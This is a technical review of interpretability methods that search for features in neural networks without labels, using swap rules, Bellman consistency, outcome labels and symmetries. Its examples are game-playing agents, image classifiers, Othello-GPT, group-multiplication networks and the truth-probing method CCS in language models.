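Dumas and colleagues trained their Pong players with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that trains a policy together with a value function and uses the value function's estimates to judge which moves turned out better than expected. In some agents, the policy and value function shared their early layers. They searched mainly in the most capable of the agents with separate policy and value networks. This agent first learned by playing against itself, then against a random mixture of itself and its earlier versions.

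To build contrast pairs, the researchers let two agents play each other and recorded what each player saw at every time step. One moment of play gives a state s from the first player's side and a state s′ from the second player's side. They ran both through the same network, took the activations of one layer, and trained a probe f to output values between −1 and 1 with the loss

L = [f(s) + f(s′)]² + α · ([1 − |f(s)|]² + [1 − |f(s′)|]²)

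The first term is the swap rule. The second, the informative term, replaces the confidence loss of CCS and has an adjustable weight α. For outputs of 0.6 and −0.4, the first term is 0.04 and the bracket after α is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Outputs of 0 and 0 satisfy the swap rule but make the bracket 2, so the constant solution no longer minimizes the loss.

With some versions of the informative term, the search found directions in the late layers of the value network that behaved like the value. In early layers and in the policy network, it found directions for which side the ball was on and which side the ball was approaching, both of which change sign under the swap. Changing α made little difference.

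The informative term may be part of the problem. It rewards outputs near 1 or −1, but these agents rated nearly every position as even until the ball had passed the paddle. If the agent's estimate is 0 in nine states out of ten and 1 or −1 in the rest, the bracket averages 1.8 for the estimate and 0 for the ball's side, which is always 1 or −1. The ball's side therefore has the lower loss for every positive α, and at α = 0 a constant output minimizes the loss again. A bonus for variance would also favour the ball's side, whose variance is 1, over the estimate, whose variance is 0.1. A probe could magnify small departures from 0 until they reached 1 or −1, but it would then show who was ahead and not by how much.

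As a baseline, Dumas and colleagues trained supervised probes on every layer, using the value network's outputs as labels. These probes could read the value from the policy network, where the search without labels had failed. The information was therefore present, but the search returned something else that obeyed the rule. However, the labels came from a different network, so the probes' success doesn't show that the policy network has its own estimate of the value. It may only represent the ball and the paddles in enough detail for a probe to work out what the value network would output.

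The success in the value network is also limited, because the search recovers a number that the network already outputs. This output is normally a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, so a direction for the value exists there by construction. Finding that direction shows that the swap rule can work where the value is the most salient feature.

Dumas and colleagues described the work as an initial exploration. They judged the probes from visualisations and did not measure how closely a probe matched either the agent's value estimate or the rewards the agent later earned. They also tried to remove the unwanted features by normalisation, but never tested their implementation thoroughly. One commenter suggested moving the paddle so that it misses the ball by an increasing distance. This would be a good test, because the value should fall as the miss becomes certain, while the ball's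 side and direction stay the same.

### Whether strong players obey the rules

A search by player swap also assumes that the agent's own estimate changes sign when the players swap. Chess engines allow a direct test of this because they output their evaluations. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays at a superhuman level. Leela rates a position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, from the viewpoint of the player to move. The study altered positions in four ways that should leave this rating the same or nearly the same, and counted how often the rating changed.

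| Change | Positions tested | Rating moves by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give each side the other's pieces and let the other side move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |

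The first row is the player swap, which leaves the rating unchanged from the moving player's side and flips its sign from White's side. Leela's ratings follow this rule closely, partly because the network receives the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so swapping the sides changes little of the input. A network without that input format would have to learn the symmetry from its games.

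The recommended-move check is a form of Bellman consistency. Chess gives no reward before the end, so a position should be worth as much as the position after the best move. Leela's ratings break this rule by more than 0.05 in about one position in five, compared with one in 250 for the player-swap rule. Small changes are legitimate because each move leaves less of the game uncertain, and Fluri and colleagues do not count them as failures. But a search that penalises every departure from the Bellman rule would penalise Leela's real evaluation far more often than a search based on the swap would.

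The failures are rare but can be severe. In the paper's examples, rotating or mirroring a board changed the estimated chance of winning by up to 69%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but rated Black's chance at 0% after that move. Random testing understates how bad the failures can get. When a genetic algorithm bred pawnless positions to maximise the inconsistency, between 0.2% and 0.5% of them had an inconsistency above 0.5, compared with 0.05% of random ones.

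These ratings come from the network combined with a look-ahead search of 400 positions, whereas a probe reads the network alone. When Fluri and colleagues let Leela search 3,200 positions, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, which suggests that the network alone breaks the rules more often than the table shows. They also found violations of all four rules in Stockfish. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites later work which found that deeper searches made Stockfish much more consistent, and that for each position the differences disappear beyond some depth. More search can make the output more consistent, but it doesn't change the activations that a probe would read.

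Language models are much less consistent about chess. Hu and colleagues asked six models to evaluate 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated by 180°. Even the best model gave the two versions ratings within three pawns of each other in only 10.6% of pairs, and the models often declared the rotated positions illegal. Fluri and colleagues found similar inconsistency in language models' forecasts. On 10.9% of questions, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to an event and its negation added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. Making a model obey one rule need not make it obey others. Instructing GPT-4 to consider both versions of each question reduced these failures to 2.9%, but its inconsistency between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

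Leela's estimate violates the swap rule in rare cases, so a search could favour the wrong feature. If a layer represents the material balance, that feature has a swap loss of zero, while Leela's estimate has a small positive loss.

### Losses for games with one player

The swap rule requires an opponent whose gain is the player's loss. A commenter on the post by Dumas and colleagues asked what one could do without an opponent, and the reply included notes by Robert Klassert, one of the four researchers. He proposed letting the trained policy and several noisier versions of it play, and recording the activations and rewards. A separate linear probe for each version, including the original, would then turn normalised activations into value estimates. A final hyperbolic tangent would squeeze each estimate into the range from −1 to 1, so the rewards would have to be scaled to fit.

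He listed four terms from which to build the loss.

| Term | What it asks of the estimate v | Reward information | What else passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman error | v equals the reward plus the discounted v of the next state | Every reward | Nothing, if the data are complete and the discount is below 1 |
| Returns | v equals the discounted sum of the rewards that followed | The same rewards, added up | Nothing, given enough games |
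| Variance | v differs between states | None | Any feature that isn't constant |
| Dominance | v is at least as high as the estimate for each noisy policy | None | Any feature |

The fourth term is the most original, because it relies on a fact about policies that needs no rewards: adding noise to near-optimal play should make it worse. For each state and each noisy policy i, the loss is

[v(s) − vᵢ(s) − k²]²

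where k is a number that training can choose freely. Since k² can't be negative, the loss reaches zero whenever v(s) is at least vᵢ(s). The notes describe this term as completely unsupervised, but it does not narrow the search. Take any direction in the activations as the policy's estimate, and for the noisy policies use the same direction with a lower constant. The policy's estimate is then higher in every state, whatever the direction represents. Adding the variance term only rules out constants. Dominance could help if the first or second term tied each estimate to the rewards of its own policy, but those terms identify the value without it.

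The objection that using true rewards is "cheating" applies to the first two terms. It clearly applies to returns, because the sum of later rewards is a label for the state, so fitting a probe to it is ordinary supervised probing. The Bellman term supplies the same information in another form.

Both terms also favour the correct value over the agent's mistaken estimate. If a Pong player overestimates its reach, rates a position highly and then loses the point, a probe trained on the lost point learns to give that position a low value. The commenter who raised the objection suggested using a feature's effect on behaviour instead, but saw that this makes it hard to separate what happens from what the agent expected.

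### Bellman consistency with one reward at the end

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe with a Bellman loss on real activations. Their agents were language models solving mostly mathematical problems. Each new token (a word or piece of a word) counts as a step, and the only reward is for the final answer, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The value of an unfinished answer is therefore roughly the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

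The probe V was a small network with two layers. Its loss was the sum of squared temporal-difference errors, which are the gaps between successive estimates:

δₜ = γ · V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁) during the answer, and δ = r − V(s_T) at the end

The researchers supplied one bit of reward information per answer, and the Bellman rule propagated it back to the earlier tokens. According to Xu and colleagues, this is better than fitting a probe directly to the final reward at every state, because such a probe could rely on fixed properties of the question.

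The loss also has the double-sampling problem, which gave a constant a lower loss than the correct values in the random walk. Here it favours estimates that change too gradually. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time and one step of the reasoning decides the outcome. Without discounting, the correct values are ½ before that step and 1 or 0 after it. This jump of ½ adds its square, ¼, to the loss. If the probe instead outputs ¾ or ¼ after the step, there are two jumps of ¼, one at the step and one when the reward arrives, and together they add only ⅛. Holding the later estimate fixed while adjusting the earlier one, as in fitted Q-evaluation, avoids the problem.

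Xu and colleagues judged the Bellman probe by how well it ranked questions, which such a distortion does not affect. They read the probe's estimate before the model began its answer and computed the AUC, the probability that the estimate was higher for a question the model went on to answer correctly than for one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe's AUC averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe on all the activations and 0.52 for the models' stated confidence. At the end of the answer, the Bellman probe's AUC was mostly above 0.8.

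Question length alone scored 0.62. For one of the four models, Qwen3.5-0.8B, length predicted success better than the probe on both sets of questions (0.77 against 0.71, and 0.65 against 0.63). The probe may therefore partly measure how hard a question looks. Testing before the answer begins also can't show the advantage claimed for the Bellman loss, because only the question's fixed properties are available at that point. Comparing the probe with the same small network fitted directly to the final reward would show whether the Bellman rule adds anything.

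The estimate depended on very few activations. After Xu and colleagues removed more than 99% of the probe's inputs, keeping those with the largest weights, the AUC hardly fell. They then set the top 1% of these "value neurons" to zero in a 7-billion-parameter model, one layer at a time. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over four layers, but was still 74.6% when they removed random neurons instead. Factual recall, which they tested in one layer, changed by less than 4 percentage points.

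This shows that the neurons matter for reasoning, but not that they represent value. A model that lost its estimate of success should misjudge its chances, but this model lost the ability to solve the problems. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, so removing them could do damage for other reasons. Short factual answers may also survive the damage because errors have fewer steps in which to accumulate.

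A second probe in the same work used far more reward information. To predict how much each paragraph of an answer raised or lowered the chance of success, Xu and colleagues had the model finish the answer several times from the end of every paragraph and calculated how often it succeeded. Using this probe to choose among four candidate continuations gave an average accuracy of 72.3% on three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) also fitted a probe to outcomes, using the scores of several sampled answers to predict a model's average success on a question. Their linear probe was competitive with a separate value network as large as the model, and was often more accurate. A simple supervised probe can therefore estimate value without the Bellman rule when scored answers are available.

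### Outcomes as labels in robot policies

Many robot policies learn by imitating demonstrations and receive no rewards, unlike language models rewarded for correct answers. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such policies represent how close they are to succeeding. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, takes camera images and an instruction such as "push the plate" and outputs movements. The researchers kept the models fixed and recorded 311,719 frames from 1,400 successful and failed attempts at simulated tasks.

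They labelled every frame. In a successful attempt of length T, the frame at time t received

v = 0.99^(T − 1 − t)

so the labels rise to 1 as success approaches. Every frame of a failed attempt received 0. These are the returns of Klassert's second term, for a reward of 1 on success. The reward information was one success or failure per attempt, but the researchers also used the time of success to calculate a label for each frame. They state that they do not claim to have found a Bellman-consistent value function.

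A linear probe on the policy Pi0.5 had an R² of 0.74 on new attempts at familiar tasks and 0.55 on unfamiliar tasks. Elapsed time and task identity each explained almost nothing alone. Together they could still help the probe, since some tasks are easier than others and late frames tend to be closer to success. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared pairs of frames from the same task and time step whose labels differed by at least 0.2. The probe gave the higher score to the correct frame in 94.2% of 4,605 pairs, and in 92.2% on average over ten runs with different layers and random seeds. Knowing only the task and the time would give 50%, so this control rules them out as explanations.

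A second control randomly swapped the labels within each pair, and accuracy fell to 50%. Any probe would score about 50% against random labels, whatever it had learned, so this control checks only the scoring procedure.

Other comparisons suggest that much of the signal was visible in the images. CLIP and DINOv2, two general image models that do not control robots, reached an R² of 0.51 on unfamiliar tasks, close to the policy's 0.55. Random projections reached 0.39. An image of a gripper holding the plate contains a good deal of information about success. In a different set of simulated tasks, the Pi0.5 probes had negative R² values on the unfamiliar ones, meaning they did worse than always guessing the average.

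One test changed the instruction but not the image. The value of a scene depends on the goal, so an arm approaching the plate should score higher with "push the plate" than with "open the drawer". One probe gave the original instruction the higher score in only 53.7% of cases. With a different random seed or a different layer, the average score was slightly higher for the wrong instruction. The probe can therefore order frames within a task very accurately even though its score hardly depends on the instruction.

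Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to choose movements. They sampled 16 candidates from the policy and tried the first five actions of each in the simulator. If a candidate succeeded, they kept it. Otherwise they added the probe's score to the simulator's reward and kept the candidate with the highest total. The success rate at pushing the plate was 26.7% with the policy's default choice, 33.7% with a random candidate, and 44.3% with this method. A wine-rack task also improved, but a drawer task did not. Because the method also used the simulator's rewards and successes, we can't attribute the improvement to the probe alone. Selecting candidates with the simulator's information but without the probe would show how much the probe adds.

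An agent may not act on an estimate, even an accurate one. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) could often read the better action from inside language-model agents that then chose a worse one.

### Comparing chosen and rejected lines of play

An agent's choices are another source of information, and they reflect what the agent prefers even when it is mistaken. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) used AlphaZero's choices to look for chess concepts in it that people might not know. The earlier *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* started from human concepts and showed that supervised probes could predict many of them from the network's activations. Schut and colleagues had no particular concept in mind, so they had nothing to label.

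AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations, guided by its network's evaluations. From this tree the researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and lines that it rejected. Let zₜ⁺ be a layer's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ the activations after t moves of a rejected one. They looked for a vector v that satisfies

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t

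and has the smallest possible sum of absolute weights, which favours vectors with few nonzero entries. As written, a vector of zeros satisfies every inequality, so a working version has to require some minimum difference. The problem is convex, which means that it has no false minima in which a search can get stuck. Unlike the training of a CCS probe, the search can't end with a worse solution because of an unlucky start.

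Unlike the swap rule, the inequalities determine the sign of v, because reversing v would place the rejected lines above the preferred one. But many different vectors can satisfy them. If two vectors do, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. AlphaZero's general estimate of who is winning should also satisfy most of the inequalities, since that estimate guided the choice between the lines. A feature specific to the preferred line, such as the square where a bishop ends up, could satisfy them too.

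Schut and colleagues therefore filtered the vectors, first by whether they stood for something teachable. For each vector, they collected positions in which it was prominent and trained a student, an earlier and weaker version of AlphaZero, to imitate the final version's moves in them. They kept the vector if, on other positions for the same concept, this student agreed with the final version more often than a student trained on unrelated positions did. This removed 97.6% of the vectors. They then looked for signs of novelty, keeping only vectors that could be reconstructed better from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

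Nearly all the vectors satisfied a rule about AlphaZero's preferences, but very few picked out positions from which a student could learn something general. Some of the rejected vectors may represent real concepts that were too difficult for the student. But we would also expect this result if most vectors that satisfy the inequalities represent accidental features of particular lines of play.

The researchers gave the search no rewards or labelled positions. The comparisons came from AlphaZero's look-ahead, which depends on its own evaluations and the rules for winning a game. This largely avoids the objection to true rewards, because if AlphaZero misjudges a position, the comparison will reflect that mistake. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* applies the same contrast between better and worse lines to Leela, and looks for many features at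 once instead of one vector at a time.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tested the surviving concepts. They solved puzzles built from positions in which a concept was prominent, studied AlphaZero's solutions to further examples, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. All four did better after the study phase. In the journal version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the study preliminary and its result a proof of concept. With only four players, chance could account for some of the improvement, as could growing familiarity with AlphaZero's style. The players may well have learned something from the puzzles, but because nobody knew beforehand what a vector should represent, their scores can't show whether they learned the concept it represents in AlphaZero.

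## Searches that transform the input: rotations, player colours and replaced words

A photograph has no opponent, reward or next state, but a researcher can still change it in a known way, for instance by turning it, and look for features that keep their value or change to match. The same goes for a sentence whose words the researcher replaces. If φ(x) stands for a layer's activations on input x, and g for the transformation, a layer is equivariant in the simplest way when

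φ(gx) ≈ M · φ(x)

for some fixed matrix M. Some map between the two sets of activations exists whenever the activations contain enough information to reconstruct the image, because one could reconstruct it, turn it and run the network again. The equation is therefore informative only because M is a plain matrix and has to work for every image. The count based on Schur's lemma assumed that such a matrix exists.

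### Undoing a flip inside an image classifier

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, looked for such matrices in AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They transformed a photograph, ran it through the first few layers, applied a fitted linear map to undo the transformation's effect on the activations, and let the remaining layers classify the result. AlexNet's top-ranked category is wrong for 43% of untransformed photographs. The table gives the error rate for transformed ones.

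| Where the map acts | Flipped left to right | Flipped upside down | Shrunk to half the area | Turned by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 44% | 75% | 61% | 75% |
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 45% | 44% |
| Layer 3 | 45% | 46% | 49% | 47% |
| Layer 5 | 44% | 51% | 50% | 53% |

A linear map in the first layer repairs nearly all the damage from rotating a photograph or flipping it upside down. Maps in deeper layers repair less. Left-to-right flips need no repair because AlexNet is already largely invariant to them. Lenc and Vedaldi counted 99.6% of the channels (detectors that the network applies across the whole image) in its fifth layer as approximately invariant to these flips. Only 18% were invariant to upside-down flips, which AlexNet was not trained on. The map also helped a good deal with rescaling, by their own figures, although they describe the network as invariant to that too.

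The results for the deeper layers are weaker evidence of equivariance than they look. In the first two layers, fitting the map to the activations was enough. From the third layer on, a map fitted to produce the right category labels gave far fewer classification errors than one fitted to the activations, although it reproduced the activations less accurately. So a linear map can restore the information AlexNet uses to classify images, but it captures the rotation's effect on the activations as a whole less well. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) also objects that the method covers only maps made up of a matrix and a constant, and that its results are hard to interpret.

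A network whose output follows a symmetry exactly may still have layers that don't. Suppose one hidden unit measures the brightness of a picture's left edge, no unit measures the right edge, and the output doesn't depend on that hidden unit. Flipping the picture changes the unit's value to the brightness of the right edge, which no matrix can compute from the layer's original values, but the output is unaffected. Bökman and Kahl (2023) show in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* that an equivariant network does not, in general, have to have equivariant layers, but they conjecture that convolutional networks trained to be equivariant do have them. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* that, for a large class of networks, some choice of weights computes the same function with equivariant layers. The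 theorem requires the function to determine the weights in a suitable sense, and it doesn't cover AlexNet, which is not exactly equivariant.

### Rotated copies of one detector

A layer can also follow a rotation by containing many copies of a detector, each for a different angle. Rotating the image then shifts the activity from one copy to the next, so M mostly reorders the neurons. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found many families of such copies in InceptionV1, another image classifier, including a family of ten curve detectors. To check that the detectors are copies, one can rotate image patches that activate one of them and see whether the others respond at the expected angles.

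Other families of detectors respond to the same feature at different sizes, in different colours or in mirror image. Detectors for small circles are in early layers and those for large circles are in later layers, while detectors for dog snouts come in left-facing and right-facing pairs. Some detectors respond to one colour on one side and the opposite colour on the other. Rotating such a detector by 180° has the same effect as swapping its two colours, so its angle and hue are not independent.

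Olah and colleagues found these families largely by examining neurons one at a time, then used the symmetry to organise them. Their list suggests that a search by rotation alone would return detectors for curves, lines, colour contrasts, object boundaries and fur direction, all of which turn with the image. Requiring a feature to return to its starting value only after a full turn excludes line detectors, since a line looks the same after a 180° turn, but it doesn't separate curves from colour contrasts. The families also have gaps and exceptions, so a search for exact copies would miss some members.

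As a further check, Olah and colleagues trained a network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. As they had predicted, it learned curve, boundary and fur detectors like those in InceptionV1. Its accuracy was "abysmal" because they had not tried to tune it, but the experiment suggests that the families arise naturally from training on photographs rather than from the researchers' interpretation.

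### Sparse autoencoders that allow for symmetry

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. It needs no labels, but it treats a square and a tilted square as unrelated, so it may use a separate dictionary entry for every orientation. In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) train an autoencoder to give an image the same dictionary entries in every orientation and to reconstruct the activations for one standard orientation. A separate matrix M converts these into the activations for a quarter turn, and applying M twice gives those for a half turn.

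They measured how well M predicts the activations of rotated images, and compared this with assuming that the activations don't change. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Network | Images | R² if nothing changed | R² with the matrix | Share of the rest that the matrix explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Drawn shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 | 99% |
| Small fully connected network | Drawn shapes | 0.668 | 0.998 | 99% |
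| Pretrained vision transformer | Drawn shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 | 62% |
| ZooBot | Galaxies | 0.908 | 0.942 | 37% |
| DinoBloom | Blood cells | 0.777 | 0.883 | 48% |

For the three large pretrained networks, the high R² values in the fourth column, which Erdogan and Lucic emphasise, come mostly from activations that barely change. One matrix explains between 37% and 62% of the part that does change, so the assumption behind a linear search by rotation is only roughly true of these networks.

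In a test with planted features, the equivariant autoencoders recovered the correct directions better than ordinary ones when there were more features than dimensions, even though they reconstructed the activations less accurately. For the trained networks, Erdogan and Lucic trained probes on each autoencoder's output. On the drawn shapes, the probes answered 180 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular shape was present or where it was, and those based on equivariant autoencoders did best. They also did best at classifying galaxies and blood cells. But the type of a galaxy or cell doesn't depend on its orientation, so a method that discards orientation has a built-in advantage on those two tasks. The researchers also used the labels to choose which dictionary entries each probe could use. Symmetry reduces the number of candidates, but a person still needs labels to find the entry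 for spiral galaxies.

### Black and white, or mine and theirs

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small language model that receives only a list of moves, not the board, and predicts which moves are legal next. Nonlinear probes could still recover the state of the board from the model's activations, but linear probes did poorly.

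Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had been trained to predict the wrong quantity. A linear probe trained to classify each square as black, white or empty was at most 75.0% accurate, compared with 98.7% for a nonlinear one. A linear probe trained to classify whether the disc belonged to the current player or the opponent reached 99.6%.

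A little algebra explains the gap. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. Then

m = c · p

is 1 if the disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Multiplying by p gives c = m · p. If a layer represents m and p along two directions, the colour is the product of two features, and a weighted sum can't compute a product. Black discs have m and p both 1 or both −1, and white discs have one of each, so any weighted sum of m and p has the same average over the two black cases as over the two white ones. A probe can still recognise empty squares. Averaged over a full game, about 46% of squares are empty, so a probe that identifies all of these and guesses the colour of the others would score about 73%, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured.

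These probes were supervised, but the same distinction would determine the outcome of a search without labels. For example, a disc may already be on the board when someone makes a move.

| What the move does to the disc | Black or white | Mine or theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | Stays the same | Changes sign |
| Captures it | Changes sign | Stays the same |

A researcher who thinks of discs as black or white would search for a feature that stays constant until a capture. A linear search for it would fail, or would return something else that stays constant, such as whether the square is occupied. A search for a feature that changes sign on every move except a capture could find "mine or theirs". If the researcher left out the captures, p would also fit, since the turn changes with every move. Subtracting the average activations for each move number would remove p, much as CCS removes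 the difference between "Yes" and "No". "Mine or theirs" on one square would still be hard to tell from the same feature on another square. Only the captures distinguish them, and the researcher has to replay the game to find out when captures happen, which also supplies the labels.

Nanda and colleagues describe the original mistake as "projecting our preconceptions". They confirmed the new description by adding the "mine" or "theirs" direction to the activations to change a disc's owner. The model's predictions then differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when the activations were left unchanged. Some of the model's attention heads, which collect information from earlier moves, also attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025)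 trained seven language models on the game and reported up to 99% accuracy in connecting their features to the board without supervision, which suggests that more than one model learns to represent the board.

### Replacing the words and keeping the structure

*Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) used a transformation that should change a sentence's meaning but not its grammar. For example, "Maple syrup is delicious" and "Neural networks are interesting" have little in common except their structure, in which "syrup" and "networks" play the same part. To produce such sentences, the researchers had the language model BERT replace the words in 150,000 Wikipedia sentences one by one, leaving function words such as "the" and "of" in place.

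They then trained a linear map f from the activations of another language model, ELMo, to a list of only 75 numbers, keeping ELMo itself fixed. For two words in a sentence, they computed f(first word) − f(second word). Training made this difference similar to the difference for the corresponding words in a rewritten version of the sentence, and dissimilar to the difference for the most easily confused pair of words from an unrelated sentence. Without the second requirement, f could meet the first by giving every word the same output.

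Ravfogel and colleagues tested the result by taking 400,000 words in context and finding each word's nearest neighbour before and after applying f.

| What a word shares with its nearest neighbour | Original activations | After the map |
|---|---|---|
| The same word | 73.6% | 28.4% |
| Grammatical role, such as subject or object | 58.0% | 69.9% |
| Role of the word it depends on | 47.3% | 60.3% |
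| Full path to the top of the sentence's tree | 16.6% | 25.3% |

The map discarded much of the information about each word's identity and kept more of the grammar. When Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the training on an ELMo with random weights, only 46.1% of neighbours shared a grammatical role, so the improvement depends on what ELMo had learned. Still, three quarters of the neighbours occupied a different place in the tree, and the trees came from automatic parsers, not from linguists. The method also doesn't produce trees, so the researchers trained a parser on labelled sentences to get them. With 50 sentences, the parser found the correct parent and relation for 61% of words using the 75 numbers, compared with 52% using the original activations and 60% using only each word's part of speech. With 500 sentences, it reached 83% using the 75 numbers and 82% using the original activations.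 Hänni, who describes this work as a search by relations, thinks a method that reliably recovered linguists' trees without labels would be a big win for linguistics.

The match is modest partly because the replacements don't always preserve the structure. For example, BERT turned "we're not proposing to give rollbackers the reviewer right" into "we're not preparing to hear hits the dirt lady". Ravfogel and colleagues also filtered the replacements by part of speech, but they saw no major difference without the filter.

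Replacing words preserves more than grammar. Each rewritten sentence has the same number of words as the original, with the function words in the same places, so a feature recording that a word is the fourth of nine would satisfy the rule perfectly. After the map, adjectives formed separate clusters according to where they occurred in the sentence, which could reflect grammar, position or both. Comparing sentences of equal length but different structure would help separate the two.

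### Three accounts of a network that multiplies permutations

When a transformation replaces words, the researcher can't be sure what it preserves. Small networks trained on group arithmetic avoid this problem because the task consists only of a group whose properties are all known. The group here is the 120 permutations of five objects, and applying one permutation after another gives a permutation in the same group. A network with one hidden layer receives two permutations, a and b, as arbitrary symbols and has to output ab, the result of applying b and then a.

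Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such networks multiply matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every permutation, and on their account the network proceeds as follows:

1. It looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Its hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. It scores every possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab) · ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. The trace is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix.

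In the most closely studied network, scores predicted from two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the outputs. The representations were the sign, which is 1 or −1, and the standard representation, which consists of 4 × 4 matrices. Removing the part of the hidden activations that matched ρ(ab) in the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found no matrix multiplication apart from the sign. They concluded that the networks sort permutations into cosets, which are sets such as "all permutations that send object 1 to place 5". Suppose b sends object 1 to place k, and a moves whatever is in place j to place 5. Then ab sends object 1 to place 5 exactly when j = k. A hidden neuron can check this by addition. If the five places have the values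 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the neuron can add the value of k and subtract the value of j. When k and j are both place 2, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0. When k is place 2 and j is place 4, the sum is 2 − (−2) = 4. If the sum is not zero, ab does not send object 1 to place 5, and enough checks of this kind leave only one possible answer.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart from the outputs. In the standard representation, the trace of a permutation's matrix is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus 1. Chughtai and colleagues therefore predict that the score for an answer c is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. The number of objects they send to the same place is also the number of these cosets they share. The correct answer shares five cosets with ab and scores 4, and an answer that differs from it by swapping two objects shares three and scores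 2. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this connection, and argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their account equally well.

The hidden layer gave them better evidence. In 128 networks trained on five objects and 100 trained on six, nearly every neuron received an input that was almost constant within the cosets of some subgroup, which wouldn't be expected if the networks were multiplying matrices. The neurons replace negative sums with zero, so each one misses about half of the sums that should make it respond. If the coset account is right, a neuron that took the absolute value instead would respond to every sum except zero, so they predicted that this change would improve the network. When they made it, accuracy stayed perfect and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

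Both accounts agree on which representations a network uses, and therefore on which part of the activation space matters, but the symmetry determines nothing beyond that. The entries of the standard matrices span 16 dimensions, and a neuron that tracks where one object goes computes a weighted sum of the same entries, plus a constant. We can't tell from the group alone which weighted sums the neurons use, or what the network does with them. Chughtai and colleagues also trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and these learned different sets of representations. Stander and colleagues found that neurons using the same kind of subgroup could match different representations in different runs while behaving identically, so some of that variety may come from how Chughtai and colleagues described the networks.

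Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, offered a third account based on ρ-sets, which are finite sets of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute. The 4 × 4 matrices, for example, permute the five corners of a four-dimensional version of a tetrahedron. The permutations that move corner 1 to corner 5 form a coset, so one can describe the same neuron using either matrices or cosets. Wu and colleagues tested their account with compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to derive a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy with less computation than checking all 14,400 pairs of permutations. An explanation that leaves out something important will usually give a poor guarantee, even if it correlates well with the activations.

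## Planted rival features: negation consistency in language models

Researchers have tested search by rule most thoroughly on the concept of truth in language models. The rule is that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. Rival features are easy to plant in text. A researcher can add a word or an opinion to each question at random, then check whether the search finds truth or the planted feature.

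### The original result

CCS combines a consistency term that expresses this rule with a confidence term that penalises undecided outputs. In 2022, Burns and colleagues tested it on six language models: RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0. Their ten datasets covered review sentiment, text topics, whether one sentence follows from another, story endings, questions about a passage, and common sense. The table gives average accuracy without T0, whose training data included nine of the ten datasets.

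| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers, adjusted so that each answer is equally common | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
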